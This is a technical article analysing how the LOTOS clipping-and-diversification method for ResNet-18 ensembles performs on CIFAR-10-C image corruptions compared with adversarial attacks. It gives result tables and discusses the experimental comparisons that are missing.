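One pass through the training data took 33.2 seconds for three ordinary ResNet-18 networks, 74.9 seconds with clipping and 79.3 seconds with LOTOS. The LOTOS penalty adds only 4.4 seconds, but it depends on clipping, which more than doubles the training time. TRS took 158.2 seconds and adversarial training 312.6. The number of pairs to compare grows from 3 to 36 when an ensemble grows from three members to nine, although each comparison requires little computation.

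Removing batch normalization lowers clean accuracy. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025), a dissertation that includes the LOTOS work, reports results for single ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Clipped networks had a clean accuracy of 95.3% with batch normalization and 92.1% without it. Their accuracy under PGD was 24.5% with it and 41.4% without it, compared with 22.2% for an unclipped network. Each ensemble member therefore loses about three points of clean accuracy in the setting where LOTOS gains most. DLA networks failed to train without batch normalization.

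Independent tests of LOTOS appear to be scarce. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's dissertation also applies clipping to machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training examples from a trained network. The method briefly retrains the network on adversarial versions of those examples, using the wrong labels that the network gives them. It works better when these adversarial examples would also fool a network trained from scratch without the removed data, so the higher transferability that clipping causes helps with unlearning, although it hurts an ensemble.

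## The direct test of clipping and diversification on corrupted images

Nearly all the evidence for LOTOS comes from attacks. One experiment tested it on ordinary corruption, and it appears to be the only published test of clipping and diversification together on corrupted images. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues added the experiment in an appendix to their 2025 paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It was not in their October 2024 preprint. Clipping raised average accuracy from 58.0% to 65.9%, and LOTOS raised it further to 67.9%. Most of the improvement was on random noise, and both methods lowered accuracy in fog.

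### Results by corruption

The experiment compared three kinds of ResNet-18 ensemble trained on CIFAR-10. The original ensemble had no constraint. The second clipped every layer's spectral norm at 1, and the third used LOTOS, which also trains the clipped members to be sensitive to different directions. None of the networks had batch normalization, which would have undone part of the clipping. Each ensemble probably had three members, as in most of the paper's other tests.

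The table gives accuracy on 12 corruptions from CIFAR-10-C. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, show the change in percentage points at each step.

| Corruption | Original | Clipped at 1 | LOTOS | Change from clipping | Further change with LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 36.1% | 56.0% | 61.6% | +19.9 | +5.6 |
| Shot noise | 42.9% | 60.1% | 64.5% | +17.2 | +4.4 |
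| Speckle noise | 45.8% | 58.9% | 62.7% | +13.1 | +3.8 |
| Impulse noise | 27.0% | 37.8% | 44.5% | +10.8 | +6.7 |
| Pixelation | 44.3% | 69.0% | 70.8% | +24.7 | +1.8 |
| Frost | 62.5% | 72.8% | 74.8% | +10.3 | +2.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 55.7% | 63.7% | 63.8% | +8.0 | +0.1 |
| Spatter | 73.5% | 77.6% | 78.2% | +4.1 | +0.6 |
| Zoom blur | 71.8% | 74.1% | 73.8% | +2.3 | −0.3 |
| Motion blur | 71.2% | 71.6% | 71.8% | +0.4 | +0.2 |
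| Saturation | 87.4% | 84.6% | 84.4% | −2.8 | −0.2 |
| Fog | 77.5% | 64.9% | 63.3% | −12.6 | −1.6 |
| Average | 58.0% | 65.9% | 67.9% | +7.9 | +1.9 |

The paper does not state the severity of the corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*, supply the 10,000 test images at each of five severities, and their benchmark averages over all five. The scores here look more like those for heavy corruption. The original ensemble scored 77.5% in fog, close to the 76.6% that Ford and colleagues measured for an ordinary network in the most severe fog. By contrast, Yin and colleagues' ordinary network averaged 90.0% over all severities. But networks without batch normalization may just be weaker, so this comparison doesn't establish which severity was used.

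The table also has no error bars. With 10,000 images and an accuracy near 60%, the choice of test images alone gives each score a standard error of about half a point, so the small differences between clipping and LOTOS on the three blurs and on saturation could be chance. The gains from LOTOS on the four noises are too large to be explained by the choice of images, but they could partly reflect a lucky training run. Corruption accuracy can vary by several points between runs, as it did with Suppress and Diversify. The four gains are also weaker evidence than gains in four separate experiments would be, because the same trained networks produced all four scores.

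### Random noise and the other corruptions

Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues report only the overall average, but separate averages for random noise and for all other corruptions are more informative. These group averages are again calculated from the published table.

| Group | Original | Clipped at 1 | LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four random noises | 38.0% | 53.2% | 58.3% |
| Eight other corruptions | 68.0% | 72.3% | 72.6% |

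Clipping added about 15 points of accuracy on the four types of random noise and 4 points on the other corruptions. Diversification with LOTOS added about 5 points on noise and only 0.3 on the other corruptions, so noise accounts for almost 90% of its total gain. On noise, clipping removed a quarter of the original ensemble's errors, and LOTOS removed 11% of those that remained. On the other corruptions, LOTOS removed only about 1% of the remaining errors.

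Clipping produced its largest gain on pixelation, while the average gain on the other seven corruptions in the second group was only 1.4 points. Like noise, pixelation mainly affects fine detail, so the large gain may mean that clipped networks depend less on such detail.

The overall average also depends on which corruptions are tested. The main benchmark of Hendrycks and Dietterich has 15 types, three of them random noise. The LOTOS experiment used eight of these 15 and all four of the extra types, including speckle noise, so noise makes up a third of its average instead of a fifth. If noise made up a fifth and the other types behaved on average like the eight non-noise types tested, clipping would add 6.5 points and LOTOS a further 1.3.

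The seven missing types are defocus blur, frosted-glass blur, snow, brightness, contrast, elastic deformation and JPEG compression. The paper gives no reason for leaving them out. It is hard to predict how including them would change the average, because Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both improved accuracy under frosted-glass blur but reduced it under contrast loss, and clipping might do the same.

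### The loss in fog

Accuracy on foggy images fell from 77.5% to 64.9% with clipping and to 63.3% with LOTOS, so the LOTOS ensemble made about 60% more errors on them than the original. The overall average doesn't show this loss because the gains on noise and pixelation are so large. On a mix of noisy and foggy images like those in the test, the LOTOS ensemble would be more accurate than the original only if fewer than about 59% were foggy.

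Training on noise and training on attacks caused similar losses in fog, perhaps because those networks learned to rely on coarse structure. A Lipschitz bound may add to the problem because fog weakens contrast, which brings pictures of different classes closer together. If the distance between two pictures shrinks to 40%, the largest difference the bound allows between their scores shrinks by the same factor. An ordinary network can respond steeply enough to separate the faded pictures, but a clipped network may not be able to. The contrast corruption would have been a good test of this explanation, since it reduces contrast without adding a fog pattern.

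Saturation was the mildest corruption in the test. Clipping lowered accuracy on it by 2.8 points, and adding LOTOS hardly changed it further. The paper does not report clean accuracy for these ensembles, but the saturation scores suggest that clipping lowered it slightly. If so, better clean accuracy does not explain the gains on noise.

### Why diversification might help mainly with noise

Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues attribute the results to clipping, which stops small disturbances from drastically changing a network's output, and to LOTOS, which prevents different members from "failing for the same noise in the inputs". It was plausible but not guaranteed that clipping would help against random noise, because it limits a layer's largest response but constrains its average response to noise much less. The experiment shows that it helped a great deal in these networks.

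The second step fits the difference between noise and the other corruptions. Suppose a small disturbance $\delta$ changes one member's score gap by $u\cdot\delta$ and another's by $v\cdot\delta$. If the matrix $\Sigma$ records how strongly the disturbances in each pair of color values vary together, the correlation between the two changes is

$$\zeta = \frac{u^{\top}\Sigma\,v}{\sqrt{(u^{\top}\Sigma\,u)(v^{\top}\Sigma\,v)}}.$$

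When the noise is independent across pixels and equally strong in each, $\zeta$ is the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $v$. Members that respond to perpendicular directions then have uncorrelated responses, so averaging cancels much of the noise. When a corruption changes many pixels together, the responses of these members can still be correlated.

For example, in a two-pixel image, one member might respond only to the first pixel and the other only to the second. Independent noise in the pixels gives $\zeta=0$. A random change in brightness that shifts both pixels by the same amount gives $\zeta=1$, so averaging the members cancels none of it. Fog and blur also change neighboring pixels together, which may be why diversification helped so little against them.

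However, the experiment measured only the accuracy of whole ensembles, not whether their members failed on different noisy images. LOTOS might instead have made each member more robust to noise. Training can satisfy the LOTOS penalty by shrinking a layer's responses as well as by changing which input directions the layer responds to most strongly, and the threshold in the main experiments required only a modest difference between members.

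The accuracy of individual members would help distinguish between these explanations. If clipped and LOTOS members each scored 50% on noise, the additional gain from LOTOS would have to come from combining its members. If the LOTOS members scored 55% instead, most of the gain would come from stronger members. Individual LOTOS members were less robust to attacks than clipped ones, which favors combination as the explanation, but robustness to attacks does not determine accuracy on noise.

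The size of the gain is consistent with both explanations. Across all the corruptions, LOTOS added an average of 1.9 points to an ensemble that was already averaging its members. In Sakai and colleagues' experiment, averaging ten networks instead of using one added 2.5 to 3.0 points in total on corrupted images.

Larger ensembles would provide another test of whether LOTOS outperforms clipping because it makes the members' responses less correlated. If so, its advantage should grow with the number of members. The advantage did grow under black-box attack, but nobody appears to have tested this on noise.

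### The same kind of ensembles under attack

Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 ensembles without batch normalization against white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows every member's weights. They used PGD with 50 steps, AutoAttack, and MORA, which is designed to attack ensembles. The table compares the gains against these attacks with the gains on noise.

| Disturbance | Original | Clipped at 1 | LOTOS | Gain from clipping | Further gain with LOTOS |
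|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four random noises | 38.0% | 53.2% | 58.3% | 15.2 | 5.1 |
| PGD | 21.5% | 37.4% | 39.9% | 15.9 | 2.5 |
| AutoAttack | 18.9% | 31.5% | 33.3% | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| MORA | 18.2% | 31.0% | 32.4% | 12.8 | 1.4 |

Clipping helped about as much against attacks as against noise. Diversification helped two to four times as much against noise as against attacks, and supplied a quarter of the total gain under noise but 10% to 14% under attack. The theory of ensembles predicts this difference, because only an attacker can search for weaknesses that all the members share. Diversification's gains under attack are small but larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.7 points.

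The table's accuracy levels under noise and under attack are not comparable because they cover different sets of pictures. The corruption scores appear to count every corrupted picture, including those the ensemble would have misclassified when clean. The paper defines robust accuracy as accuracy on attacked versions of pictures the model originally classified correctly. If clean accuracy is near 90%, counting all pictures instead would reduce the gains under attack by roughly a tenth, which is too little to change the comparison with noise.

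The black-box scores are 1 minus the transferability rate, so they also leave out every picture on which the attack failed to fool the surrogate. This explains why the original ensemble scored lower under black-box PGD (16.4%) than under white-box PGD (21.5%), even though the white-box attacker knows far more.

For example, suppose the surrogate and the ensemble both classify 1,000 clean pictures correctly. The attack fools the surrogate on 800 of them, and the ensemble still labels 130 of those correctly, which gives a black-box score of 16%. If the ensemble also labels the other 200 altered pictures correctly, it is right on 330 of the 1,000, or 33%. The white-box score can't use the black-box formula because the ensemble would be both source and target. The formula would count only the examples that fool the ensemble, so the score would always be zero.

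Diversification added 5.8 points under black-box PGD, slightly more than on noise. Neither disturbance was fitted to the ensemble, so neither had a special tendency to exploit weaknesses that the members share. But a black-box score depends on which images fooled the surrogate, so the two gains may be similar by coincidence.

A further white-box experiment added clipping and LOTOS to two older methods for diversifying ensembles, again using MORA.

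| Base method | Alone | With clipping | With LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRS | 10.3% | 13.2% | 14.5% |
| DVERGE | 19.7% | 26.8% | 29.2% |

LOTOS again added little beyond clipping, 1.3 points for TRS and 2.4 for DVERGE. LOTOS alone scored 16.8% in this comparison, about half the 32.4% in the earlier table. The paper does not explain the difference, but the likely reasons are that these networks kept batch normalization and that the researchers used the settings recommended for MORA. If batch normalization reduces the benefit against noise as much as it seems to against adversarial attacks, the corruption results for standard networks would be less impressive.

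### Comparisons that are missing

The experiment has three kinds of ensemble, and several questions about noise would require others:

- **A single clipped network.** Without one, the gain from clipping can't be separated from any gain from combining clipped networks. Under black-box attack, three clipped networks did hardly better than one, so combining them may add little on noise too.
- **A diversified ensemble without clipping.** LOTOS always includes clipping, so the table doesn't show whether diversification would also add 5 points to ordinary networks. An ensemble trained with DVERGE or TRS could have tested this.
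- **Networks trained on noisy pictures.** Gaussian augmentation removed about three quarters of an ordinary network's errors under shot noise in Yin and colleagues' experiment. Clipping and LOTOS together removed 38% here. The networks and possibly the severities differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but Gaussian augmentation is simpler and needs no ensemble.
- **A larger single network** with the same clean accuracy as the ensembles, which might be equally robust.

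The results also come from one dataset of very small images, one network design and one clipping value. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues varied the clipping value in their attack experiments but not on corrupted images. A higher value might keep most of the gain on noise and lose less accuracy in fog, while a lower one might increase both the gain and the loss. LOTOS is designed mainly for convolutional layers, and the researchers note that it may be less efficient for other kinds, so the results may not hold for vision transformers.

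Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's dissertation, completed in December 2025, repeats the conclusion that LOTOS improves robustness to non-adversarial noise, but it refers readers to the paper for the details and adds no new measurements on corrupted images. The comparisons that are still missing would take little work, because the LOTOS code and the CIFAR-10-C images are public and small networks like these train quickly.
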